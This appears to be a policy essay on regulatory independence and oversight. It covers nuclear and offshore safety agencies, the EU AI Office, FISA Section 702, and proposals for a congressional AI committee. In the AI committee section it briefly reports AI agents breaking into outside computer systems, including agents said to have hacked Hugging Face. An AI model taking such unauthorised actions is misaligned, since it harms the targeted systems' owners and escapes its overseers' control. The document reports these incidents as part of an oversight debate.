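Separation did not quickly produce a good safety regulator. The Government Accountability Office reported in 2016 that the safety bureau's restructuring had not fixed long-standing weaknesses in its oversight. The split was also easy to reverse, because it rested on orders from the interior secretary, which a successor could change. In April 2026 the Interior Department announced that it would merge leasing and safety again in the Marine Minerals Administration, while keeping revenue collection separate.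 The offshore industry's association blamed the two overlapping agencies for delays and inconsistent decisions, according to Associated Press' *Trump administration to rejoin offshore drilling agencies* (2026).

The complaint about overlap is reasonable, since a company that wants to drill has to satisfy both bodies. But the department could have set common deadlines and shared files without putting the same leaders in charge of leasing and inspection. Stevenson (2026) reported the merger's completion on 13 July in *Interior seals offshore energy agency merger*. Three weeks later, the new agency proposed loosening rules on exploratory drilling in the Arctic.

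### A regulator with no reason to say yes

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which took over the Atomic Energy Commission's safety work in 1975, gains almost nothing when a good reactor opens, but its officials may face hearings and ruined careers if a bad one melts down. The harm from refusing a reactor is hard to see, like the harm from delaying a drug. If a utility builds a coal plant instead, no investigator will blame the NRC for deaths from the plant's smoke.

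The US record on licensing reactors since 1978 looks bad. According to President Trump's executive order of May 2025, companies completed 133 of the reactors that the US authorised between 1954 and 1978. Only two of those authorised since then have entered commercial operation, both at the Vogtle plant in Georgia. The firm NuScale said it spent about $500 million preparing an application for one small reactor design.

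Utilities stopped ordering reactors in the 1970s and hardly any applied to build one for the next three decades, so the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) had few applications to refuse. Applications resumed in 2007, and the NRC eventually licensed fourteen large reactors. Companies finished two, abandoned two others in South Carolina after spending about $9 billion, and never seriously started the rest. Critics of the NRC can answer that many firms never applied because they knew what the process would cost, and the number of approvals cannot show whether they are right.

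Researchers also disagree about how much regulation raised construction costs. The physicist Bernard Cohen argued in *The Nuclear Energy Option* (1990) that tightening rules had quadrupled the cost of a plant, beyond the effect of inflation. Builders had to tear out finished work when requirements changed. In *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction* (2020), Philip Eash-Gates and colleagues found that more than half of the rise in costs between 1976 and 1987 came from indirect costs such as engineering and supervising labour. They also found that safety rules explained only part of the increase in the cost of containment buildings, which more than doubled between 1976 and 2017.

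Indirect costs can include the paperwork that regulators demand, so the two accounts overlap. Regulation clearly made American reactors more expensive, but Cohen's factor of four is probably too high an estimate of what the NRC alone added, since poor management and falling productivity caused much of the increase.

Limiting the NRC's mandate to safety also did not stop it from considering the industry's finances. In late 2001 its staff suspected cracks in the reactor at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio and considered ordering an early shutdown, but they let the owner run it into February 2002. Workers then discovered that acid had eaten a hole the size of a football through the steel of the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold back the pressure. The NRC's inspector general concluded that the staff had made the decision largely to spare the owner the cost of an early shutdown.

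### The push for faster licences

Congress tried to correct the NRC's incentives with the ADVANCE Act of 2024, which passed with large majorities from both parties. The act required the agency to rewrite its mission statement so that licensing would be efficient and would not "unnecessarily limit" the use of nuclear energy. This is milder than a duty to promote nuclear energy, because an official can comply by dropping a pointless requirement without caring how many reactors are built.

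The 2025 executive order went much further. It set a national goal of quadrupling nuclear capacity by 2050 and ordered the NRC to revise all its regulations within eighteen months. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Directs Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2025) describes the aim as balancing safety concerns against economic and security benefits. The NRC must decide on a new reactor within eighteen months. If it takes longer, the order caps the hourly fees the NRC can charge the applicant.

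In June 2025 the president also dismissed Christopher Hanson, a Democratic NRC commissioner, who said he received no reason. The Supreme Court's *Slaughter* ruling a year later left commissioners like him with little legal protection from dismissal. E&E News' *How the NRC lost its independence* reports that officials from the Energy Department, which promotes nuclear power, joined a board steering the NRC's reforms. White House staff review the agency's decisions before publication. Even industry lobbyists had worried that the president would appoint figureheads to rubber-stamp reactors, but POLITICO Pro (2026) reports that the experience of the new chairman, Ho Nieh, and his colleague Douglas Weaver eased those fears.

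Meanwhile, the agency's workforce of nearly 3,000 shrank by about 500 between July 2024 and June 2026, according to a Government Accountability Office finding cited in Nuclear News' *NRC reviews first 100 days after reorganization*. The White House budget for 2027 would cut almost 200 more positions. FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule* reports that Commissioner Bradley Crowell told senators in May that the people leaving were "the very senior, most experienced folks" and that interns and fellows would replace them.

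Two new rules were finalised this autumn. One, from October, lets applicants reuse test data from demonstration reactors authorised by the Energy or Defense Department. Opponents fear that classified data will keep outsiders from checking the evidence, and that the NRC will rely on the judgement of the projects' sponsors. The NRC replied that it has delegated nothing and that every applicant must still meet the same standards.

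The other rule covers hearings announced on or after 3 December 2026 in which members of the public contest a licence. National Law Review's *Navigating Nuclear* (2026) describes three tracks based on complexity, and The Vanguard USA's *NRC sets six-month limit for some contested hearings* (2026) gives their time limits as eighteen, twelve and six months. Hearings will start as soon as the NRC accepts an objection, and may end before its staff finish their technical review. Objectors could therefore have to make their case without seeing the staff's conclusions.

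It is too early to say whether faster reviews have made any reactor less safe, and shorter reviews may just contain less waste. But the NRC now combines fixed deadlines with fewer experienced reviewers, and deadlines seem to have done damage at the Food and Drug Administration. To check whether the same is happening at the NRC, an overseer could have outside engineers re-examine a sample of reviews, including some that staff finished close to the deadline.

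### Choosing a remedy

Separate agencies are the strongest remedy, because a disagreement between promoters and inspectors then has to become public or go to someone with authority over both. After 167 men died in the Piper Alpha oil platform disaster in 1988, a British inquiry recommended removing offshore safety from the Department of Energy, and the government moved it to the Health and Safety Executive. Separation costs more and needs two sets of specialists. It should also be required by statute, or the next minister can undo it as easily as the US Interior Department did.

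A government with few specialists may at first manage only to put promotion and safety in separate divisions of one agency. This keeps inspectors close to the people who understand the technology, but one director settles disputes between the divisions and may also set the inspectors' budget and promotions. Milton Shaw showed at the Atomic Energy Commission how much a director can suppress that way.

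A safety division is harder to overrule if it has a veto. The board that investigated the loss of the space shuttle *Columbia* in 2003 recommended that NASA create an independent technical authority. It would control waivers of safety requirements, get its money directly from headquarters and have no responsibility for schedules or cost. A veto works only if engineers can use it without ending their careers. A veto also recreates the problem of a body with no reason to say yes, so a safety division that refuses permission should have to give reasons that an outsider can test.

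Deadlines address delay directly, but their effect depends on what happens when an agency misses one. Automatic approval would reward an applicant for submitting a confusing file. A cap on fees would make the agency cover the cost of careful work. A better rule would require officials to publish, on the due date, the questions they still cannot answer, who has to answer them and by when. Everyone, including the legislature, could then see whether the applicant is withholding data or the agency is asking for something useless.

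For a technology that could cause a disaster, it seems best to have a separate safety agency that publishes its reasons and has deadlines for its decisions. If legislators set the acceptable level of risk, the agency can approve a project because the project meets that standard, whether or not the agency favors building it.

### The EU AI Office

The European Commission's AI Office enforces the EU's AI Act against companies that make general-purpose AI models, the kind behind chatbots and software agents. It also helps European firms develop and adopt AI. The office is part of the Commission's digital policy department, whose job includes making Europe more competitive in technology. It reported on both its enforcement and its innovation work at a meeting of the Act's advisory forum on 16 November (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). The US Commerce Department, which houses CAISI,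 has similar interests.

Since 2 August 2026 the office has been able to demand documents, obtain access to models for testing and require corrective measures, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). The Commission can fine a model's maker up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that within the month the office sent formal questions about safety and outside testing to developers of some of the most advanced models, and other questions to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data.

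Few people are available to read the answers. Earlier in 2026, 40 of the 140 staff at the European Commission's AI Office worked on safety (Agence Europe, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*). In July, its evaluation unit had 36 people (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). Recruitment was due to bring the whole office to about 165. A report by the think tank Pour Demain, cited in Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, recommended at least 160 people by 2030 for supervising general-purpose models alone.

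A reactor cannot start without a licence from the NRC, so an overcautious or understaffed NRC delays it. But a company can release an AI model in Europe without the office's permission, and the model stays on the market if the office hesitates. There is therefore little danger that the office will block models through caution or delay. Its dual mandate and staff shortage both make it less likely to act against a model.

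Politicians have already postponed other parts of the Act. Under amendments in force since July, the rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, will not apply until December 2027 at the earliest. But Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) points out that the same amendments strengthened enforcement, and they did not delay the office's powers over general-purpose models. The postponement is weaker evidence of bias than the Japanese regulator's years of inaction over tsunamis.

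Moving enforcement to an independent agency would take new legislation, and the office could lose some of its few experts. A quicker reform would give the safety staff their own budget and a right to publish their findings on a model. If the Commission declined to act on a finding, it would have to explain why to the European Parliament and to the Act's scientific panel of independent experts. The panel can already warn the office about dangerous models, but the Act does not oblige the office to act on a warning.

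## Giving legislators sight of a secret programme

Japan's nuclear regulator learned of Chubu Electric's false earthquake data from a whistleblower. Legislators often find out about failures the same way, because they cannot watch hundreds of agencies. When a programme is secret, most of the people who would normally tell them cannot speak. To supervise a weapons or surveillance programme, or a classified AI project, a legislature needs another way to learn what the agency does.

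### Inspections and complaints

McCubbins and Schwartz (1984) argued that Congress held few oversight hearings because it relied mainly on complaints, which took less effort than routine inspection. Scholars had previously taken the small number of hearings as a sign of neglect. The paper, *Congressional Oversight Overlooked*, compared routine inspection, in which legislators examine a sample of an agency's work, to a police patrol, and complaint-driven oversight to a fire alarm. Under complaint-driven oversight, the legislature gives people the right to see an agency's decisions and challenge them, and it steps in when somebody objects.

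Legislators have good reasons to prefer responding to complaints over carrying out inspections. Inspectors spend much of their time on conduct that bothers nobody, and they miss most violations because they examine only a small sample. Complaints point to problems that voters care about, the people complaining do most of the work of finding them, and a politician who helps gets the credit. McCubbins and Schwartz thought complaint-driven oversight was usually more effective as well as cheaper.

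People can complain about an agency only if they know it has affected them. A company knows when it loses a licence, but someone whose phone calls an agency records may never find out. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), the US Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to American surveillance of foreigners' communications because the lawyers and journalists who brought it could not show that the government had intercepted their own communications, and any proof would have been secret.

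Complaints may also be mistaken or self-serving, and *Learning from Oversight* (Lupia and McCubbins, 1994) examines what legislators actually learn from them. A legislator overseeing a secret programme may have only one informant and nobody to check the story with, whereas in an open field she could compare what rival groups tell her.

Routine inspection is then the main alternative. It seems worthwhile, since Feinstein found in *Congress in the Administrative State* that oversight hearings have a sizeable effect on how agencies behave, even though Congress is badly designed to hold such hearings.

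### When hiding a problem pays

Suppose an agency finds a fault in its programme, and hiding it would avoid a delay costing $20 million. If legislators discover the concealment, they will impose budget cuts and dismissals that hurt the agency as much as losing $200 million. Hiding the fault pays if:

gain from hiding > chance of inspection × chance that the inspector detects the fault × penalty

Suppose an agency has a 25 per cent chance of being inspected, and an inspector without technical training has a 20 per cent chance of detecting the fault. The agency therefore has a 5 per cent chance of getting caught and the expected penalty is $10 million, so it does better by hiding the fault.

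If the programme were open, there might also be a 30 per cent chance that an outsider would notice the fault and complain. The agency would escape only if both the inspector and the outsiders missed it, which has a probability of 0.95 × 0.70, or 66.5 per cent. The expected penalty would rise to $67 million.

Legislators can restore some of the scrutiny that classification removes. The table is based on the assumptions that a protected channel for leaks to the legislature adds a 10 per cent chance that an employee will report the fault, and that technical training raises an inspector's chance of detecting it to 80 per cent.

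| Programme | Chance of getting caught | Expected penalty | Does hiding pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open | 33.5% | $67 million | No |
| Classified | 5% | $10 million | Yes |
| Classified, with a leak channel | 14.5% | $29 million | No |
| Classified, with trained inspectors | 20% | $40 million | No |
| Classified, with both | 28% | $56 million | No |
| Classified, with both, but a penalty of $50 million | 28% | $14 million | Yes |

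The last row is included because classification can also reduce the penalty an agency faces. Legislators who cannot tell voters what they found will struggle to win support for cutting a popular agency's budget, so they need a way to publish at least their conclusions.

The numbers are invented, and few officials would make this calculation. The official who gains from hiding a fault may also have retired before anyone finds it. But the example shows why a law that only requires more inspections can achieve less than expected. Untrained inspectors would have only a 20 per cent chance of detecting the fault, even if an inspection were certain.

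An agency also has to suffer more for hiding a fault than for admitting it. Otherwise it has nothing to lose by keeping quiet. For this reason, the US aviation regulator waives penalties for many honest mistakes that pilots report within ten days.

Channels that let staff report concerns to legislators can fail if senior officials block the complaints. Under a 1998 law, American intelligence staff can take an urgent concern to Congress, but the complaint goes through an inspector general and then the head of the agency. In 2019 the acting director of national intelligence held back a complaint about President Trump's dealings with Ukraine. The congressional intelligence committees learned of it only because the inspector general told them it existed. Such channels also depend on human employees, so they will weaken if AI systems take over most of a programme's work.

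### The Windscale report

On 10 October 1957, workers at Windscale in north-west England found fuel burning inside a reactor that made plutonium for British bombs. Radioactive iodine spread over the surrounding farms, and the authorities had milk from about 200 square miles poured away. Sir William Penney, who had led the design of the British bomb, finished an inquiry within weeks.

Prime Minister Harold Macmillan refused to publish Penney's report because he was trying to persuade the US to share nuclear weapons information again and feared that evidence of British mismanagement would put Congress off. Parliament got a shorter official account in November, which blamed inadequate instruments and errors of judgement by the staff. The full report came out in January 1988, more than thirty years after the fire.

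The government kept quiet about the polonium that had escaped from the reactor, which had been making it for bomb triggers. Farmers could therefore protest only about the milk, which they saw being poured away. Outside scientists did not begin estimating the polonium's effects until 1983.

Despite the secrecy, further reviews led the government to create an inspectorate for commercial reactors, although it had no power over the organisation that ran Windscale. But Macmillan, who was supposed to oversee the programme, had the whole report and withheld it for his own reasons. A legislature therefore needs a right to the original documents, because a minister who summarises them may have as much to hide as the agency.

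### The Church Committee

A right to information achieves little if the legislators who hold it prefer not to use it. For almost thirty years, a few senior members of Congress supervised the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) informally. In 1956 the Senate rejected a proposal for a joint intelligence committee by 59 votes to 27. Senator Leverett Saltonstall, who took part in the supervision, said that CIA officials were willing to talk but that there was information he "would rather not have".

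The arrangement ended after the *New York Times* reported in December 1974 that the CIA had been spying on Americans inside the United States. The Senate set up a temporary committee under Senator Frank Church. The committee, which had about 150 staff, interviewed some 800 people and examined about 110,000 documents. It found that the CIA had opened more than 200,000 letters and that three telegraph companies had given the National Security Agency (NSA) millions of private telegrams. It also found that the FBI had sent Martin Luther King an anonymous letter that he took as a suggestion to kill himself.

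A leak to a newspaper started the inquiry, but routine inspection uncovered most of the abuses, because few of the victims knew that anyone had opened their letters and so few could have complained. The committee also had little reason to protect the agencies, because it was going to close in 1976 and its members did not have to preserve a long relationship with the people they questioned. Its critics said that the publicity damaged legitimate intelligence work, which is a real drawback of this kind of inquiry.

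Both chambers then created permanent intelligence committees. In 1978 Congress passed the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA), which set up a secret court to approve surveillance of suspected foreign agents inside the US.

### What the court and the privacy board could see

From 1979 to 2012 the surveillance court approved more than 33,900 applications and rejected 11. The approval rate is weak evidence for critics' claim that the court is a rubber stamp, because government lawyers can rewrite or withdraw an application that a judge dislikes. Reggie Walton, the court's presiding judge, reported that its questions had led to substantive changes in 24 per cent of cases over three months in 2013.

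A bigger weakness was that the judges usually heard only the government's side and depended on it for the facts. Under one programme, the NSA collected records of nearly all Americans' phone calls, showing who had called whom and when. Each day it checked new records against a list of suspicious numbers. In 2009 the court learned from the government that only 1,935 of the 17,835 numbers on the list met the standard the court had set. The violations had gone on for more than two years.

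Most legislators knew even less. At a public hearing in March 2013, Senator Ron Wyden asked James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, whether the NSA collected data on millions of Americans. Clapper said it did not, at least "not wittingly". Wyden, who sat on the Intelligence Committee, knew this was wrong but could not explain why without revealing classified information.

Three months later Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, gave journalists a court order that required the phone company Verizon to hand over its customers' call records. Verizon customers could now show that the programme affected them. One of them, the American Civil Liberties Union, sued, and in 2015 an appeals court ruled that Congress had never authorised the programme. Congress ended the bulk collection a few weeks later.

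The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, a small agency with access to classified files, had meanwhile examined whether the phone programme worked. The NSA's director had said that its surveillance programmes helped against 54 terrorist plots or activities. In January 2014 the board reported that it had found no threat to the US in which the phone records made a concrete difference to the outcome of an investigation. It also concluded, by three votes to two, that the programme lacked a sound legal basis. The board was not simply hostile to the NSA, since six months later it judged another surveillance programme valuable and largely lawful.

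In January 2025 President Trump dismissed the board's three Democratic members, leaving only one of its five seats filled and no quorum. Two of them sued and won in a district court, but an appeals court put the ruling on hold. *FISA Section 702 Lapsed on Friday*, a commentary published by Homeland Security Newswire in June 2026, described the surveillance oversight bodies as "deliberately disabled".

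The board belonged to the executive branch. Congress could give the board's work to one of its own agencies, such as the Government Accountability Office. Presidents might resist giving that agency classified files, so the law should specify which files it can demand.

### Powers that expire

The programme that the board judged valuable in 2014 rests on Section 702 of FISA, which Congress added in 2008. The section lets intelligence agencies collect the communications of foreigners abroad from American companies without a separate court order for each person. The agencies also pick up messages from Americans who write to those foreigners, and can search the collection for an American's name without a warrant.

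Congress gave Section 702 an expiry date and renewed it in 2012, 2018 and 2024. When a power is due to expire, its supporters, rather than its critics, need a majority in both chambers and usually the president's signature, which gives officials a reason to release information and accept limits. In 2023, with renewal approaching, the government published a court opinion describing more than 278,000 improper FBI searches, including one batch that covered 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign. Congress tightened the rules the next year, but a warrant requirement failed in the House by a vote of 212 to 212.

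Congress did not renew Section 702 before it lapsed on 12 June 2026. The House passed an extension to 2029 with more reviews of FBI searches, but the Senate voted 52 to 47 against taking it up (Banner and Backbone, *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?*). Democratic support had collapsed after Trump chose Bill Pulte, the housing official who had accused Lisa Cook over her mortgages, to run the intelligence director's office temporarily (Sledge, 2026, *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*). The House then defeated a short-term extension by 218 votes to 198.

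The surveillance continued after the law lapsed. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026), the law keeps existing authorisations in force until they expire, and the surveillance court had reportedly approved another year in March, so agencies can keep collecting until 17 March 2027. The director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, testified in November that the lapse had not substantially reduced collection. After March 2027, the government would generally need an individual court order for each target.

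An expiry date can be useful even if it changes almost nothing for nine months. An abrupt end favours the agency, because few legislators want the blame for an attack that happens the next day. The grace period made it safer to vote no, while still leaving a real deadline in March. The Brennan Center, which campaigns for limits on surveillance, used the grace period to argue that members should not let warnings about surveillance going "dark" frighten them into renewing the law without reforms.

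Supporters of a power can also avoid a separate vote on it. Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, says Section 702 can pass this year only if Congress attaches it to a larger bill. Reform groups object that putting it in the annual defence bill would prevent a real vote on requiring warrants.

Legislators are also debating renewal while the public can't see the most important evidence. When the court approved the programme for another year in March, it objected to filters that let analysts pull up Americans' messages without the required approvals or records. *US Government Hiding Secret Court Ruling About How It Spies on Americans* reports that the government's own deadline for reviewing the ruling for release passed on 13 September. The ruling was still secret when two senators demanded an explanation this autumn.

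The FBI's director, Kash Patel, says that more than 99 per cent of its searches follow the rules. But Homeland Security Newswire's *Why Is the Government Hiding Court Rebuke on Warrantless FISA Surveillance?* points out that the agencies did not log the filtered searches as searches. Audits and annual counts could therefore miss them, and legislators could learn nothing about them from a compliance rate calculated from the logs.

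Congress could fix this by barring the court from approving the programme for another year until the government has published the court's previous ruling, with redactions where necessary. This would give the agencies a reason to publish on time, since they seem to face no penalty for missing the present deadline.

### Technical advice for legislators

In July 2003 Vice President Dick Cheney briefed Senator Jay Rockefeller, the senior Democrat on the Intelligence Committee, on a secret programme of warrantless surveillance. Rockefeller could not discuss the briefing with his staff or a lawyer. He wrote to Cheney by hand that he was neither a technician nor an attorney and felt "unable to fully evaluate, much less endorse these activities". The administration could say that it had informed Congress, even though Rockefeller could not properly assess the programme.

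Congress once had its own technical advisers. It created the Office of Technology Assessment in 1972 and put it under a board of six senators and six representatives, split equally between the parties. The office produced about 750 reports, some on classified subjects. In 1984 the physicist Ashton Carter concluded in a paper for the office that a near-perfect space defence against Soviet missiles was too unlikely to serve as a basis for policy. The Pentagon asked the office to withdraw the paper, but the office refused after outside experts had reviewed it.

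The office cost about $22 million a year, or a little under $50 million in today's money. The Republicans who won Congress in 1994 had promised to cut Congress's own spending, and they closed the office in 1995, arguing that it was slow and duplicated work done elsewhere. It was fair to call the office slow, since a major report could take more than a year, but Congress lost specialists who could tell members whether an agency's claims made sense.

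The Government Accountability Office has taken over part of the work of the former Office of Technology Assessment, and in 2019 it set up a science and technology team that publishes assessments. The Congressional Research Service also answers members' questions. Moran (2026), in *What Congress Actually Needs to Do About AI*, argues for rebuilding the old office. Whichever body does the work will need people with security clearances who can answer a question about AI in days, because a report that takes a year would describe models that companies have already replaced.

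### A congressional committee on AI

Several Democrats want Congress to set up a committee on AI. Senator Ruben Gallego asked for a Senate select committee on 9 September, after a researcher resigned from the AI company Anthropic and warned of a dangerous race to build AI systems that can improve themselves. Senator Ben Ray Luján made a similar request on 24 September, citing AI agents that had broken into outside computer systems. He argued that AI is moving faster than the existing committees can evaluate it, according to MeriTalk's *Luján Calls for Bipartisan Senate Select Committee on AI*. Both senators were responding to concerns that were already public.

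Senator John Hickenlooper also proposed a select committee in November, while Senator Chris Van Hollen favoured a joint committee of both chambers. The Center for American Progress' *A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI Is the Best Chance* (2026) supports a joint committee too, mainly because of the danger from AI systems that do AI research.

Democrats will control both chambers from January, but the committees that already deal with AI may block the proposals. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that some incoming House chairs are lobbying against a new panel to protect their own jurisdiction. Chuck Schumer, whom Senate Democrats re-elected as leader on 1 December, has not said where he stands. Ted Cruz, the Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, said that taking AI away from existing committees "makes no sense", according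 to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly*.

One practical advantage of a committee over most AI legislation is that the president cannot veto it. Each chamber can create a select committee by its own resolution, and the two together can create a joint one. The committee could then demand documents that individual members have trouble getting. In August, Senator Mark Warner and four other Democratic senators had to ask the administration how it judges the national security risk of new AI models, because its standards were opaque, according to his office's *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (2026).

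The main danger is that the committee would become an advocate for the programme it supervises, as the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy did. The surveillance debate shows signs of this. Six days before Section 702 lapsed, the Republican chairs of the Senate Intelligence and Judiciary Committees urged the administration to draft, if necessary, an executive order to fill the gap. They were asking the president to restore on his own a power that Congress was refusing to renew. But specialisation does not turn every member into an advocate. Wyden, the best-known critic of Section 702, has served on the Senate Intelligence Committee for more than two decades, which gave him the knowledge to challenge officials.

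An AI committee would face similar pressures. Members from states with large AI companies or data centres would want seats on it, staff could move on to jobs in the industry, and secret briefings about Chinese progress could make any delay look reckless.

Luján's version has a useful safeguard. *Luján Calls for Bipartisan Senate Select Committee on AI* (Keith, 2026) reports that his committee would "complement, not displace" the existing ones. Other committees could still investigate AI and write bills. Senator Josh Hawley's disaster management subcommittee, for example, is already investigating how OpenAI's agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face.

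A committee with no control over bills may achieve little. Congress's earlier AI working groups produced only road maps and basic proposals, according to Hindustan Times' *Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat*. The new committee should therefore have subpoena power and its own technical staff with security clearances, even if other committees keep control of bills.

Rotating the members would make them less likely to grow attached to the programme, but the committee would lose experience. The Senate Intelligence Committee limited its members to eight years until 2004, when the Senate dropped the limit after the 9/11 Commission argued that members needed more time to build expertise. Permanent technical staff could preserve much of that expertise as members change. The committee should also expire after four years unless both parties' leaders agree to renew it.

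In *A Congressional Commission on AI Risk is Overdue*, Zoë Baird (2026) instead proposes a bipartisan commission of public and private members, citing the 9/11 Commission as a precedent for reaching agreement quickly after a sudden change in threats. A commission could help Congress decide what to regulate, but it would normally dissolve after reporting, and AI agencies will need inspecting every year. Some private members might also come from the companies that those agencies supervise.

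Any AI committee will probably meet resistance when it asks for information. The president recently directed federal contractors to notify the White House, and coordinate with it, when Congress requests information about their work, according to Defense Daily's *Trump Says $1.5 Trillion Defense Request ‘Cannot Be Cut’*. Leading AI developers sell to the government, so the White House could learn what a committee is looking for before the committee gets an answer. Legislators could reduce this risk by requiring contractors, in the law that funds their contracts, to answer Congress directly.

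## Opening decisions to courts, the public and rival experts

American law lets people challenge agency decisions that affect them without going through Congress. An agency must answer their objections before most new rules take effect, and those people can then ask a judge to review its answers. Judges are good at noticing when an agency has ignored a law or an argument, but they seldom know whether its calculations are right, so an overseer also needs experts who don't work for the agency.

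### How an agency makes a rule

Suppose the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) wants every reactor to have an extra backup pump. Under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, it first publishes the proposal and the legal authority for it in the Federal Register, the government's daily journal. Since a 1973 ruling about cement plants, courts have generally expected agencies to release the main studies behind a proposal too. This lets outsiders see the agency's evidence while they can still dispute it.

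Anyone may then send comments, usually for a month or two. A manufacturer might supply failure records for the pump, and a utility might show that the pump would not fit. The comments go into a public file, so officials cannot plausibly claim that nobody warned them.

If the NRC goes ahead, it publishes the final rule with its reasons. These must respond to every significant issue raised in the comments, according to *Rulemaking*, an outline by ACUS, the federal body that advises agencies on procedure. Readers can often tell which objections the officials could not answer by looking for vague replies to precise objections. The rule takes effect at least 30 days after publication, or at least 60 days for a major rule.

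A company or group harmed by an agency's rule can sue. The agency must give the court its record, meaning the material officials had in front of them when they decided. Its lawyers cannot defend the rule with reasons officials thought of later. A judge can strike down a rule if it breaks a statute, if the agency skipped a required step, or if the rule is "arbitrary", which mostly means badly reasoned. In 1983 the Supreme Court ruled against the highway safety agency, which had dropped a requirement for new cars to have either airbags or automatic seat belts. The agency expected manufacturers to choose belts that drivers would detach, but it never explained why it had not required airbags instead. The justices could tell that this explanation was missing without knowing how well airbags worked.

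### How far judges will question experts

Courts are much more willing to overrule an agency on legal questions, such as what a statute means or whether the agency followed the required steps, than on technical ones, such as whether a buried canister of nuclear waste will leak.

In *Calvert Cliffs' Coordinating Committee, Inc. v. U.S. Atomic Energy Commission* (1971), the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court that hears many challenges to agencies, ruled that the Atomic Energy Commission's (AEC) rules violated a new environmental law. The law required officials to write a statement of each reactor's environmental effects, which had to "accompany" the application through the agency's reviews. The AEC's rules let the board reviewing a licence ignore the statement unless somebody raised the subject. The judges said this made "a mockery of the Act" and ordered the AEC to rewrite its rules. They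 could do so without deciding how warm water from a reactor would affect fish in Chesapeake Bay. They added that they probably could not overturn the AEC's final balance of costs and benefits unless it was arbitrary or clearly neglected the environment.

The same court, the D.C. Circuit, went further in 1976, when it reviewed the AEC's standard figures for the environmental effects of nuclear fuel and waste. The AEC had set them after a hearing at which opponents could not cross-examine its witnesses, and the court struck down the part about waste because it thought the hearing inadequate. A unanimous Supreme Court reversed that decision in *Vermont Yankee Nuclear Power Corp. v. Natural Resources Defense Council*, in an opinion by Justice William Rehnquist (1978). He wrote that judges may not normally demand more procedure than the statute requires, because agencies would then hold something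 like a trial over every rule for fear of losing in court. He also doubted that extra procedure always produces better evidence.

Cross-examination sometimes helps hold an agency to account. It drew out some of the most damaging evidence at the Atomic Energy Commission's hearings on emergency cooling. Since the Supreme Court's decision in *Vermont Yankee*, a legislature that wants cross-examination has to write it into the agency's statute.

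The Supreme Court reviewed the waste figures again in 1983. The NRC had assumed that waste sealed in underground salt would release nothing. It admitted that water might get in, but did not let licensing boards consider that possibility. The Court, again unanimous, upheld the assumption in *Baltimore Gas & Electric Company v. Natural Resources Defense Council Inc*. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor (1983) wrote that the assumption was acceptable because the NRC had disclosed the uncertainty and offset it by assuming that all the radioactive gases in the spent fuel would escape before the site was sealed. She added that judges should generally be "most deferential" about predictions "at the frontiers of science".

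More than forty years later, the US still has no permanent repository for waste from commercial reactors, so nobody has tested the prediction. O'Connor told courts to look least closely when the science is uncertain, which is also when officials have the most freedom to choose a convenient answer. She was right that judges cannot do the geology themselves, but deference also gives an agency a reason to present a choice about acceptable risk as a scientific prediction.

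For forty years, U.S. judges accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law. The Supreme Court ended that practice in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024). Judges now decide for themselves what a statute means, even on technical subjects, though they may draw on the agency's view. They still defer to agencies on facts and policy.

The NRC, for example, must ensure "adequate protection" of the public. Whether it may consider cost when deciding what is adequate is a legal question, and the D.C. Circuit ruled in 1987 that it may not. How often a pump fails is a technical question for the NRC. Some questions are harder to classify, such as when a chain of amino acids counts as a "protein" under the law on medicines, which Justice Elena Kagan asked in her *Loper Bright* dissent. Legislators can prevent many such disputes by stating which terms the agency may define.

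### Finding technical mistakes

Public comment did not stop the government from publishing a badly flawed study of reactor accidents. In *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, Wellock (2021) describes how the AEC recruited Norman Rasmussen, an engineering professor at MIT, for the study in 1972. Earlier estimates of how bad an accident could be had alarmed the public, and the AEC's leaders hoped to calm people by showing how unlikely accidents were. Nearly 60 experts worked on the study, known as WASH-1400, and the NRC published it in October 1975.

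Rasmussen's team traced each accident back to failures of parts such as valves and pumps, then combined their probabilities. If an accident requires three parts to fail independently, each with a 1 in 100 chance, its probability is one in a million. An additional 1 in 10,000 chance of a fire that disables all three parts would make the accident about a hundred times more likely. In March 1975, a worker using a candle to look for air leaks at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama started a fire that damaged several safety systems at once.

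Reviewers sent more than 1,800 pages of comments on the draft. One company listed 45 faults and counted 34 of them still in the final version. The NRC announced that nuclear plants were about 10,000 times less likely to cause fatal accidents than other human activities. The charts in the summary showed only early deaths, not later cancers, and the staff ignored requests to say so in the labels.

After Congressman Morris Udall complained, the NRC in 1977 appointed seven reviewers with a wide range of views on nuclear safety, under the physicist Harold Lewis. A year later, in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) concluded that they could not tell whether the accident probabilities were too high or too low, but that the uncertainty was "greatly understated". They approved of the method, but found the report they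 were reviewing so confusing that other specialists could hardly check it.

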